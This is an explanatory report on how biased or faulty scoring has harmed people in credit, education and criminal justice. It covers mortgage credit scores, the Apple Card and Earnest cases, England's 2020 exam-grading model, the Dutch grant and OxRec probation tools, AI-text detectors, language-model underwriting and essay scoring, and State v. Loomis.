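Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used credit records for 50 million people to measure bias in credit scoring in the US mortgage market. Because mortgage defaults can be observed only for approved applicants, they counted applicants as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years. VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted these defaults less well for disadvantaged applicants. Its AUC, a measure of predictive accuracy, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and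 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

Blattner and Nelson tested whether the gap arose because scoring companies had fitted their models mainly to white and wealthier borrowers. They built their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 variables. They trained separate models for each group, then reweighted the data so that each group counted equally. Neither step meaningfully changed the gap, whether the models were simple or advanced.

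Differences in people's credit records explain more of the gap in accuracy, between 46% and 53%. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less informative for people who had defaulted before. Most of the rest of the gap comes from people who have never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson propose that less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict in disadvantaged groups, but the evidence is only suggestive. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files often lack, did not narrow the gap.

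To estimate the harm from noisy credit scores, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how often borrowers who barely qualify repay their loans. Regulators periodically examine whether US banks serve their local communities, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. The extra loans show how applicants near the approval threshold repay. From these and other data, Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that for other applicants. Making the scores equally precise would shrink the gap in approval rates between the two groups by up to half.

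The lower accuracy is well established, although the researchers had to infer race and ethnicity from names and addresses. The figure of one half is less certain because it comes from a model of how lenders decide, and it describes an improvement no one has yet made. The problem may also perpetuate itself, because a person who cannot get a loan cannot build up a record of repaying one and may still have a thin file when they next apply.

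Information from outside an applicant's credit history doesn't always help lenders. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the Apple Card, gave some applicants with little or no credit history a second chance if they shared their record of buying Apple devices. Those who passed got a credit limit of at most $2,500. The bank ended the programme after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services.

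### The Apple Card investigation

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination and complained that customer service could not explain the algorithm. An Apple co-founder reported a similar experience with his own wife's limit. Within days, the bank raised both wives' limits to match their husbands', and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation.

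The regulator ran a regression on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the launch to the first complaints. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of disparate treatment, such as a policy of giving women lower limits, or of unlawful disparate impact. The regulator also asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained to the regulator. In every case the bank could point to lawful factors such as income, debts or missed payments.

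Many of the couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same credit limit. But lenders score people individually, and the spouses typically had different credit scores. Some couples had only one spouse named on the mortgage, and in others one spouse had several credit cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card.

The finding clears the bank of treating women differently from men with the same credit record, but leaves open whether those records were a fair basis for comparison. If a couple put the mortgage in the husband's name, only his record shows payments that both of them may have made, and a regression that adjusts for credit history treats the resulting difference as legitimate. The regulator's report describes unequal access to credit as systemic and warns that lawful scoring can perpetuate past discrimination. Its example is payday lenders,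 which typically don't report loans that customers pay off, while unpaid ones often end up on credit reports.

The regulator did criticise how the companies had dealt with customers. Federal law required the bank to give reasons when it refused someone, but not when it approved them with a low limit. Most of the public anger was about low limits, which the bank therefore did not have to explain. The bank had also made customers wait six months before they could appeal, a rule it dropped after the complaints. The regulator concluded that the bank could have avoided much of the confusion, since it was able to explain every decision when asked. In June 2020 the companies introduced a programme that gives some refused applicants step-by-step instructions for qualifying. By the time of the report more than 70,000 people had enrolled, and nearly 5,000 of them had been approved.

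### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle a case that concerned, among other things, its use of the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a college default. Like the neighbourhood in Dana's score, this input means that two graduates with the same income, debts and payment history will get different scores if one attended a college where more people defaulted. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), using the rate affected approval rates and terms for one of the company's products, and penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

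The state also objected to a "knockout rule" that automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status. A lender can apply such a rule without a model, and a statistical audit of the scores alone could miss it because the people it excludes may never get a score.

The state also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Such a test need not have been difficult, even for a lender that doesn't ask about race. The lender can estimate race from names and addresses, as Blattner and Nelson did, and then compare approvals with and without the suspect input. According to the state, Earnest's staff also made arbitrary assessments of loans, and the company had trained its models on decisions of this kind.

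The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025) reports only that the models could allegedly lead to disparate harm, and the state's announcement does not give the size of the gap or the number of people affected. The case is therefore much weaker evidence of harm than the mortgage studies. The settlement requires Earnest to stop using both the Cohort Default Rate and the knockout rule, adopt written policies and a governance structure for its use of AI, and report regularly to the state. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) explains that Massachusetts brought the case under its own Consumer Protection Act. That law is separate from the federal lending rules that changed in 2026.

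### Unequal distances to approval

Massachusetts also accused Earnest of sending refused applicants inaccurate notices that kept them from understanding their own creditworthiness. The reasons in such a notice are useful mainly if they show an applicant what to change. Fang and colleagues point out that the necessary changes can be much larger for one group than for another, and that the usual measures of bias don't capture this difference.

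Dana's score of 24% was slightly above the threshold of 20%. If she reduced the share of her income that goes to debt from 35% to 27%, and nothing else changed, the lender would approve her. An applicant who scored 35% would have to cut that share by about 26 percentage points to be approved. Any comparison of approval rates would count each of them as one refusal.

Using mortgage data, Fang and colleagues calculated the smallest feasible change that would get each refused applicant approved, giving different weights to different kinds of change. Refused women needed larger changes than refused men, even when the model met standard fairness criteria. Training the model to narrow this gap cut it by more than half with only a modest effect on its predictions, which suggests that a less discriminatory model was possible. But the researchers calculated these changes from a model and did not follow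 real applicants to see how hard they found it to qualify.

### Language models as underwriters

With a language model, a researcher can submit the same application twice and change only the applicant's race. The two applications are otherwise identical, so the comparison avoids the missing information that weakens studies of real refusals. Bowen, Price and colleagues did this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), adding a race and a credit score to real mortgage applications. Models from three leading companies recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants. The differences were largest for applicants with low credit scores and for riskier loans. When the researchers told the models to make unbiased decisions, the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank.

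The experiment provides direct evidence of disparate treatment by those models, but not of harm to borrowers, since no one received or lost a loan. It also stated each applicant's race outright, whereas a bank's file is more likely to contain hints, such as a name, an address or a college. An instruction to ignore race might work less well when the model has to infer race from those hints. Developers have since replaced the models of 2024 several times, so the gap and the remedy may not hold for the agents that now prepare loan files. A lender can check by running the same paired test on its own system, with its own forms and instructions, and repeating it whenever the model changes.

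## What harm has biased scoring done in education?

In August 2020 England's exam boards issued 718,276 A-level grades to students who had not sat the exams. Universities rely largely on A levels, which students usually take at 18, to decide whom to admit. About 39% of the grades were lower than those teachers had submitted. Four days after the results came out, the exam regulator, Ofqual, dropped the model it had used to set grades. Like the credit scores that failed people with little credit history, the model was reasonably accurate for groups but could be badly wrong about individuals.

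### How the model set a grade

Teachers had sent in both grades and rankings, but for most students the model used only the rankings. It used teachers' grades only where a school had few students in the subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) shows the calculation for an example school with 35 students in a subject.

The board started with the school's results from 2017 to 2019, when 42.7% of its students in the subject got a B or better. It then estimated whether the 2020 class was stronger than earlier ones, using GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. A national table showed how often students in each tenth of GCSE performance had gone on to get each A-level grade. Going by this table, 38.3% of the school's earlier students should have got a B or better, and 43.7% of the 2020 class. The board had GCSE records for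 only 89% of the class, so it counted 89% of the difference:

predicted share = 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%

The nearest whole number of students is 17, so the top 17 in the ranking got a B or better. The board did the same for every other grade. Finally, the boards adjusted the grade boundaries to bring each subject's results close to a national prediction, which could change the grades of students near a boundary.

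A student's GCSE results affected the prediction for the class, but they did not decide that student's own grade.

### A strong student at a weak school

Leila, a fictional student, is first in a chemistry class of 20, and her teacher has given her an A*, the highest grade. None of the school's 60 chemistry students in the previous three years got an A*. Her classmates' GCSE results are like those of earlier classes, but Leila's are in the top tenth nationally. In Ofqual's example table, 36.1% of students with results like hers get an A*, compared with 0.5% of students in the fifth tenth. If Leila replaces a student in the fifth tenth, the class's expected number of A*s rises by 0.356, or 1.8% of the class.

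| Share of class at this grade or better | A* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School's results, 2017–2019 | 0% | 5% | 25% | 65% |
| Adjustment for Leila's GCSE results | +1.8 | +3.6 | +3.4 | +2.0 |
| Prediction for 2020 | 1.8% | 8.6% | 28.4% | 67.0% |
| Nearest whole number of students | 0 | 2 | 6 | 13 |

The model predicts about a third of an A*, which rounds to none, so Leila gets an A unless the final boundary adjustment raises her grade. If one of the 60 earlier students had got an A*, the prediction would have been about 3.5%, or 0.7 of a student, which rounds to one, and Leila would have got an A*.

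An A was a plausible guess, since nearly two-thirds of students with GCSE results like Leila's don't get an A*. But the model could not determine whether she would. Her teacher might have known, but the model gave the teacher's grade no weight. Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* (2020) later tried to identify such outlying students, for whom the model would be unreliable.

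### The exception for small classes

A school's record means little if only a handful of students have taken the subject, so Ofqual made an exception. It measured class size with a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller of two numbers. The two numbers were the students entered in 2020 and the students in the school's past data:

size = 1 / (0.5/current students + 0.5/past students)

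If the size was below 5, students got their teachers' grades, and if it was above 15, the model alone determined the spread of grades. Between 5 and 15, the boards mixed the two. For example, a class with 8 current and 24 past students has a size of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30%. Leila's class has a size of 30, so her teachers' grades did not count.

The statistical reason for the exception for small classes was sound, but teachers' grades were generous. Teachers would have given an A* to 13.9% of entries, up from 7.7% in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had graded students on what they should have been able to achieve, without allowing for bad days in the exam. This generosity benefited students in small classes but not those in large ones. In music, where 69% of schools had few enough students to use teachers' grades alone, the share of students with an A or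 better rose by 16.5 percentage points. In psychology, where 8% of schools did, the share rose by half a percentage point.

Ofqual had considered lowering other students' grades to offset the inflation, but decided against it because students in large classes would then have got worse grades than their own predictions justified. These students were still at a disadvantage in competing for university places with students from small classes.

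The effect also differed by type of school:

| Share of grades at A or better | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 model | Change from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) schools | 45.8% | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive schools | 21.3% | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academies | 24.9% | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state schools | 37.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 21.6% | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

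Independent schools gained more than twice as many percentage points as comprehensives, but relative to their 2019 results the two gains were almost the same, at 11% and 10%. Colleges gained only about 1.5% on their 2019 results and did worse than in 2018. Class size probably explains much of this, because colleges tend to teach large groups and independent schools small ones. Ofqual noted that results by type of school also vary in normal years, so the exception may not account for every difference.

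### How many students lost grades

The model lowered 35.6% of teachers' grades by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. It raised just over 2%. Most students take several subjects, so they could lose grades in more than one. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* found that 10.3% of students lost three or more grades in total. The model changed 28% of the entries that teachers had graded E, the lowest pass, to fails.

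These figures don't show how often the model was wrong, because nobody knows what the students would have got in an exam. Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results, where it could compare predictions with real grades. In 51 of 55 subjects, the prediction was within one grade for more than 90% of students, excluding schools with fewer than 10 students in the subject. But this test assumed that the rankings of students were correct, and in 2020 they came from teachers who had never seen the exam. A student could also lose a university place because of a one-grade error.

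### What the regulator's equality tests could detect

Ofqual compared the model's grades with exam results from the two previous years and found no evidence of bias. It divided students into thirds by the deprivation of their home areas. In 2018, the share with an A or better was 7.8 percentage points higher in the least deprived third than in the most deprived third. This gap was 7.6 points in 2019 and 7.3 points in 2020. The gap between students eligible for free school meals and others was 6.8 points in 2018, 6.1 points in 2019 and 7.1 points in 2020.

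By this standard, a model is fair if it leaves existing gaps roughly as they were. A model that reproduces each school's past results will usually do so. If those results reflected a disadvantage, such as a shortage of chemistry teachers, the model would carry it forward and still count as fair. Suresh and Guttag call this problem historical bias.

According to Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020), the model cut the share of grades at C or better, compared with teachers' grades, by 10.4 percentage points for the most deprived third of students and 8.3 points for the least deprived. At A*, the cut was smaller for the most deprived students (4.2 points) than for the least deprived (5.9 points). Ofqual cites research that teachers overestimate disadvantaged students' grades by more, and notes that there was less room to overestimate students who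 already did well. The larger cut at C or better may therefore have corrected a larger error.

*Grading gaps in summer 2020* also found no link between social background and losing three or more grades, after accounting for school and subject. This suggests that teachers did not rank poorer students too low, since that would have made those students more likely to lose grades. The finding is much weaker evidence about the use of past results, which affected whole schools. If a school with a weak record lost many grades, its richer and poorer students would both have lost them, and a comparison within the school would show no difference. The study also lacked background data for more than 40% of students at independent schools and at sixth-form colleges.

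None of these tests would detect Leila's lost grade, because high achievers at weak schools are not a protected group. Averaging results across all girls, or all students on free school meals, hides these students' losses.

### The reversal

PoliticsHome's *The unconscious bias of standardised grades* describes how Parliament's Education Committee had heard about the danger to such students before results day. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020), a committee member said Ofqual had foreseen this problem and the advantage to small classes, but had expected to resolve them through appeals.

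On 17 August Ofqual announced that students would get the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher, and applied the same rule to the GCSE results due later that week. About 68% of A-level students had at least one grade raised. Taylor (2020) apologised in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* and acknowledged that relying on appeals had burdened teachers and left students anxious. Williamson (2020), the education secretary, conceded in *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results* that the process had produced more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve.

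The reversal disadvantaged students at schools that had adjusted their teachers' grades to match past results before submitting them. These students now got lower grades than equally able students at schools that had not made such adjustments, which was the unfairness the model had been meant to prevent. Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* reports that the model's grades would have matched the usual patterns between student groups more closely than the final grades did. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that the exam authorities had worked with integrity but had not fully communicated the models' limitations. Whittaker's *Watchdog fears public bodies will avoid statistical models following exam grading backlash* reports that the regulator also warned that public bodies might now be less willing to use statistical models.

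### The Dutch checks on student grants

England's model lasted four days in public, but a much simpler one in the Netherlands ran for more than ten years before anyone noticed that it discriminated. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk score when checking for students who received grants they were not entitled to. Students living away from home can get more money than those living with their parents, so some have a reason to register at a false address.

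DUO's risk score used three inputs and fixed rules, with no machine learning. It was higher for students in vocational education, younger students and those registered close to their parents' address. Ethnicity was not an input, but the three inputs together acted as a proxy for it. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that students with a non-European migration background were more likely to be rated high risk than those with a Dutch or European background. Under European law this is indirect discrimination, which corresponds roughly to disparate impact. An agency can defend it only by showing that the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Holstege and colleagues describe DUO's algorithm as easy to apply but lacking justification.

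An agency that mostly checks students with high scores can easily misjudge whether living near the parental home is a useful warning sign. The sign is plausible, since someone who claims to have moved two streets away might not have moved at all, but it needs testing. Suppose that 4% of students in each of two groups of 1,000 misuse the grant, and that the score is no better than chance at finding them. It flags 300 students in the first group and 100 in the second. If the agency checks everyone flagged, it will find 12 cases in the first group and 4 in the second. Misuse will then appear three times as common in the first group, although the rates are equal, and the agency will have investigated 288 honest students in that group, against 96 in the other. This is another form of selective labels, because the agency learns nothing about the students it didn't check. Checking some students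 at random would have exposed the error.

DUO's algorithm scored more than 350,000 students. European privacy law restricts collecting data on ethnicity, so auditors had to get aggregate figures on students' origins from the national statistics office to measure the disparity. Holstege and colleagues then re-examined 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019 with a method that needs no such data. The method identified a group with more vocational students, more students living near their parents, and more students aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. This group overlapped with the students the first audit had found to be disadvantaged.

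In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. Few cases of biased scoring have led to such a clear admission. The chair of the Dutch data protection authority has warned that similar rule-based algorithms are "around every corner" in government agencies.

### Predicting who will drop out

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, introduced by the state in 2012, estimates a student's chance of graduating from high school on time. *False Alarm*, a 2023 report by the news organisation The Markup, found that when the system predicted a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. The state's own analysis had found a false-alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students. A dropout score should still be less dangerous than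 a fraud score, because schools are supposed to help the students they flag.

Different graduation rates alone would produce some of that gap, as different rearrest rates did with COMPAS. A false alarm does little damage if it brings extra tutoring, but it does harm if teachers treat it as certain and expect less of the student. The effect of the flags therefore depends on whether they lead to useful help, and the evidence on that is discouraging. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used nearly a decade of data and found that the system ranked students accurately by risk. The system might have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the study could not rule out that it had no effect.

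They also argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently using only students' schools and districts. Students at high risk are concentrated in certain places, so scores for individuals add little. Helping whole schools would also avoid labelling anyone. A school's record can be a good basis for deciding where to send more tutors, even though it is a poor basis for one student's grade, as the English case shows.

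### Essay scoring, by older programs and language models

Researchers usually test automated essay scoring for bias by comparing a program's scores with those of human markers, group by group. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali did this in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (2012) for e-rater, a program that the testing company ETS used on two large English-language exams. Human and machine scores were very similar for most groups, but there were notable exceptions. Test takers from mainland China, for example, scored higher with the machine than with human markers. Bias by language background can therefore benefit people writing in a second language. A program that rewards length and standard phrasing may favour students who have memorised suitable passages.

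Language models can grade an essay from a short instruction, without training on thousands of marked examples. In *Examining the responsible use of zero-shot AI approaches to scoring essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024) had GPT-4o score about 13,000 essays by US students on a six-point scale. GPT-4o gave every group lower scores than the human markers did, by about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students and about 1.1 points for Asian American students. There was therefore little sign of added bias against Black or Hispanic students, but the extra penalty for Asian American students is unexplained. Because the study used the human scores as its standard, it cannot show whether the model or the markers treated Asian American students more fairly.

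One possible cause of biased scoring is that a model infers the writer's background from the text. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias in Essay Scoring?* (2025), Yang, Raković and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to predict students' gender and first language from their essays and, in a separate task, to score the essays. It could often infer the first language. Its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. This is consistent with bias, but essays with more obvious signs of a second language may also be harder to score, and the study could not fully separate the two explanations. Removing the student's name, the usual safeguard in human marking, would not help in either case, because the information is in the writing.

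### False accusations of using AI

Schools also use software to detect text written by AI, and an error can lead to a charge of cheating. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors labelled 61% of them as AI-generated, and about a fifth received that label from all seven. The detectors made few such errors on essays by US eighth-graders.

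The detectors relied heavily on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average rate at which the detectors mislabeled them as AI-written fell to about 12%.

The sample was small and the detectors were early. *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite. The researchers built their own detectors using a large, carefully chosen set of essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and found near-perfect accuracy and no bias against non-native speakers. The bias is therefore avoidable, at least when the developer has plenty of writing from the same exam and knows which AI model to look for. A teacher checking homework essays with a general-purpose detector has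 neither advantage.

Even a low error rate can make an accusation unreliable. Suppose that AI wrote 50 of 1,000 essays, and that a detector catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 950. That makes 19 false accusations among 59 flags, so about a third of the accused students are innocent. Now suppose the detector wrongly flags 10% of honest essays by non-native speakers. In a group of 1,000 such students, with the same amount of cheating and the same 40 essays caught, 95 of the 135 accused students, or 70%, would be innocent.

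## What has gone wrong with risk scores in courts and probation?

The three Dutch probation organisations adopted the recidivism tool OxRec in 2018, but because of programming mistakes, their software never calculated the score as its developers had intended. The organisations did not notice until the Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined the code in 2025. The Inspectorate's report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, also criticised old data, missing inputs and two inputs that may discriminate against people with a migration background. OxRec's formula had been public for years, whereas in the United States a defendant in Wisconsin challenged a score whose formula was secret. The US Congress required yearly checks of another score, used in federal prisons.

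### How the score reaches a judge

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and courts on matters such as treatment, location bans and early release. An officer investigates nine areas of a person's life, including housing, money and addiction, and then answers thirteen questions in OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The software automatically adds the resulting percentages and risk categories to the officer's report. The defendant, the prosecutor and the judge all receive that report, according to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

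The Inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mentioned an OxRec estimate. The courts publish only some of their judgments, so there are probably more. All 97 referred to the estimated chance of reoffending of any kind. The software errors distorted this estimate much more than the one for violent reoffending.

### Three faults in the software

The first fault was the swap of the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. The second concerned people who had spent less than six months in prison. The software treated them as if they had never been there, which by itself would have given them the wrong formula. Because of the swap, they got the right one:

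| Person assessed | Intended formula | Formula the software used |
|---|---|---|
| Not in prison | Non-prisoner | Prisoner |
| In prison for less than six months | Prisoner | Prisoner |
| In prison for six months or more | Prisoner | Non-prisoner |

Correcting only the swap would give short-term prisoners the wrong formula for the first time, so a programmer has to fix both faults together.

The third fault was a wrong weight for drug misuse. The published formula for reoffending of any kind adds 0.571 to the score of someone who misuses drugs, but the software added 0.512. In this type of model, the difference lowers a drug user's estimated rate of reoffending by about 6%, so someone who should get an estimate of 40% would get about 38%. The error is small compared with the others, but it lowered every drug user's score.

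### What the Dutch test of the formula could not fix

The probation services had OxRec tested before they adopted it. Its developers, at the University of Oxford, applied the formula to 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012 and found that it greatly overestimated how many would reoffend. They lowered everyone's estimate by the same factor so that the average matched the actual reoffending rate. But this correction did not change how the formula ranked people by risk, and that ranking was less accurate than in Sweden. The AUC, which measures how well a score ranks people, was 0.68 in the Dutch data and 0.75 in the Swedish data.

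One likely reason is that the weights still came from the Swedish prisoners of 2001 to 2009. The Dutch group had more drug users and more violent offenders, yet reoffended less. The services also used different definitions for eleven of the thirteen inputs, which the developers acknowledged might have made the predictions worse.

NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reports that Seena Fazel, one of the developers, rejected the criticism of the data because the team had adapted the model for the Netherlands and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. That is true, but the adaptation corrected the average and kept the Swedish weights. Fazel also said that the original developers were not involved in the software errors. The test had covered the developers' formula, but the probation services then used a different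 calculation. Nobody has measured how well the faulty version predicted reoffending.

The Dutch version lacked two of the original inputs, migration background and severe mental illness such as psychosis. For migration background, the developers gave everyone 30.75% of the input's weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. The Dutch data had no record of severe mental illness, so the formula treats everyone as if they did not have it. An officer who knows that a suspect is psychotic cannot enter this, so the suspect's score comes out lower than the developers intended.

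The Inspectorate accepts such substitutions for checking a model's average over a whole population, but not for scoring one person. It would have been better to refit all the weights without the missing inputs. The services could have done this with the Dutch data before the launch, or later with the records they had collected since 2018.

Leaving out the illness lowers the score of everyone who has it. Fazel considers this unimportant because no more than 3% of people in comparable groups have the illness, but 3% of 43,500 assessments a year is about 1,300.

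### How often was the risk category wrong?

The Inspectorate used a simulation to estimate the combined effect of the software faults and the two missing inputs. It calculated the score for every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million in all, first with the developers' formula and then the way the probation software did.

| | Reoffending of any kind | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
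| Same risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Largest errors | more than 15 points | about 5 points |

For example, a prisoner whose estimate should have been 52% but came out at 47% would move from high risk to medium. Swapping the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners caused smaller errors for violent offences because the two formulas differ less for those offences.

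The Inspectorate's simulation counted combinations of answers rather than people, so it did not show that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", as DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported. It gave a very common combination the same weight as one that never occurs in practice. In a list of all combinations, a yes-or-no input is "yes" half the time. If the Inspectorate treated severe mental illness like the other inputs, half of its simulated cases had the illness, compared with Fazel's figure of 3% for real people.

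This can change the result a great deal. Suppose the faults put 40% of people with a severe mental illness in the wrong category, but only 5% of everyone else. The overall error rate would be 22.5% in a list where half the cases have the illness, but about 6% in a real population where 3% have it.

The direction of the errors is uncertain for the same reason. In the simulation, 75% of the estimates for reoffending of any kind were too low. But the swap raised the estimates for people outside prison, so if they make up most of the real caseload, overestimates may have been much more common than in the simulation. The simulation also treated the full formula, including migration background, as correct, so some of the 21% comes from leaving out an input that the services had good reason not to use.

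Fazel ran another simulation, of 100,000 people, and told NL Times that predicted risk differed by about 1% on average. This is close to the Inspectorate's result for violent offences but well below its result for offences of any kind. An average can also hide large errors if overestimates cancel out underestimates. Neither simulation shows how many real people were put in the wrong category.

### Did the errors change anyone's sentence?

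The Inspectorate did not study the effect on officers' advice or judges' decisions, and the government believes that nobody can now establish it. Its formal response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), argues that the advice always rests on a human judgement, which cannot be reconstructed afterwards. Jessica Westerik, the director of one of the probation organisations, told Dutch television that wrongful early releases or longer sentences could not be ruled out but were very unlikely.

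In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), a member of parliament asked whether the government knew of anyone who had demonstrably received an unjustly heavier punishment because of an algorithm. The government said it did not. This is weak evidence that no one received such a punishment, since the government also says it cannot trace how the errors affected individual decisions.

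The services could still measure part of the effect. They could run the corrected formula on the answers officers have entered since 2018 and count how many people the swap and the wrong drug weight had put in the wrong category. That would replace the simulation's 21% with a figure for actual cases, although it would not cover mental illness, which officers could not enter. The services could also compare the advice given to similar people before and after they corrected the swap in autumn 2025. If officers had relied on the score, their advice about people outside prison should have become more lenient.

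### The warning about neighbourhood and income

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation services replied that the tool had no question about ethnicity. The minister responsible said the neighbourhood score selected people by their social and economic position. Neither explained why the score could not be a proxy for ethnicity. The Inspectorate found that in the following five years the services had taken no steps to measure or reduce any discrimination.

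The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its guidelines, an agency may use them only if they substantially improve the predictions, no reasonable alternative exists and the benefits outweigh the harm. The agency must also keep checking the quality of the predictions. The Inspectorate concluded that the services had not met these conditions and were therefore prohibited from using the two inputs.

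The government has not accepted that conclusion. It told parliament in March 2026 that neighbourhood, income and education correlate with reoffending, and that ignoring them could make estimates less realistic. It will remove an input only if the services' own review finds that the distinction is unjustified.

An input can correlate with reoffending without making the predictions much more accurate. For example, people in poor neighbourhoods might reoffend more often because fewer of them have jobs, and OxRec already asks about jobs. In that case the neighbourhood score would add little to the prediction. To find out, the services would have to fit the model with and without the two inputs and compare the accuracy, which they had not done. They had said that the neighbourhood score changed estimates by only 0–2% on average. If so, it probably caused little discrimination in most cases, but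 removing it would also reduce accuracy only slightly. Even a two-point change could move someone near a threshold into a different risk category. The effect of income is unknown.

### Why a public formula did not help

Anyone could look up OxRec's formula and weights in a scientific journal, but that only let outsiders check the formula. The mistakes were in the probation services' own software. Officers saw each person's percentage but not the weights behind it, and the Inspectorate found that the services had too few software tests to catch the errors.

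An employee could easily have checked the software by taking one non-prisoner's answers, working out the score by hand from the published formula, and comparing it with the software's result. A few such checks, covering both prisoners and non-prisoners, would probably have exposed the swap before the launch. No single person or group was responsible for maintaining the tool, so nobody had the job of running them.

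The Inspectorate found no mistakes of this kind in three other tools, which the services use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The problem with these tools is that their thresholds for "high risk" differ from OxRec's. "High risk" starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending in STATIC-99R, the most widely used of the three, compared with 30% for violent offences and 50% for any offence in OxRec. The software shows officers no percentage for these three tools, so an officer could easily assume that "high" always means about the same.

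### Seven months from warning to pause

The Inspectorate told the probation services about its first findings in July 2025, but they did not stop using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have carried out about 25,000 more assessments in those seven months, though some came after the swap had been corrected. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the government explained that the services needed time to agree on new ways of working because so many officers used the tool.

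Officers now advise without OxRec, and a colleague may review their judgement instead. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security expects the probation services to bring the tool back after checking all the software and making the other improvements. According to the Algorithm Register, OxRec was "in development" in February 2026 and the services were repeating the Dutch validation.

### State v. Loomis

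Eric Loomis could not have made even the simple check that would have exposed OxRec's faults. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. A report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk. The judge referred to the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

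Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated his constitutional right to due process. Its developer treated the formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that the score described groups rather than an individual, and that it took sex into account.

In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. It accepted the use of a defendant's sex to make the score more accurate. Under the ruling, judges may consider a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in a sentence.

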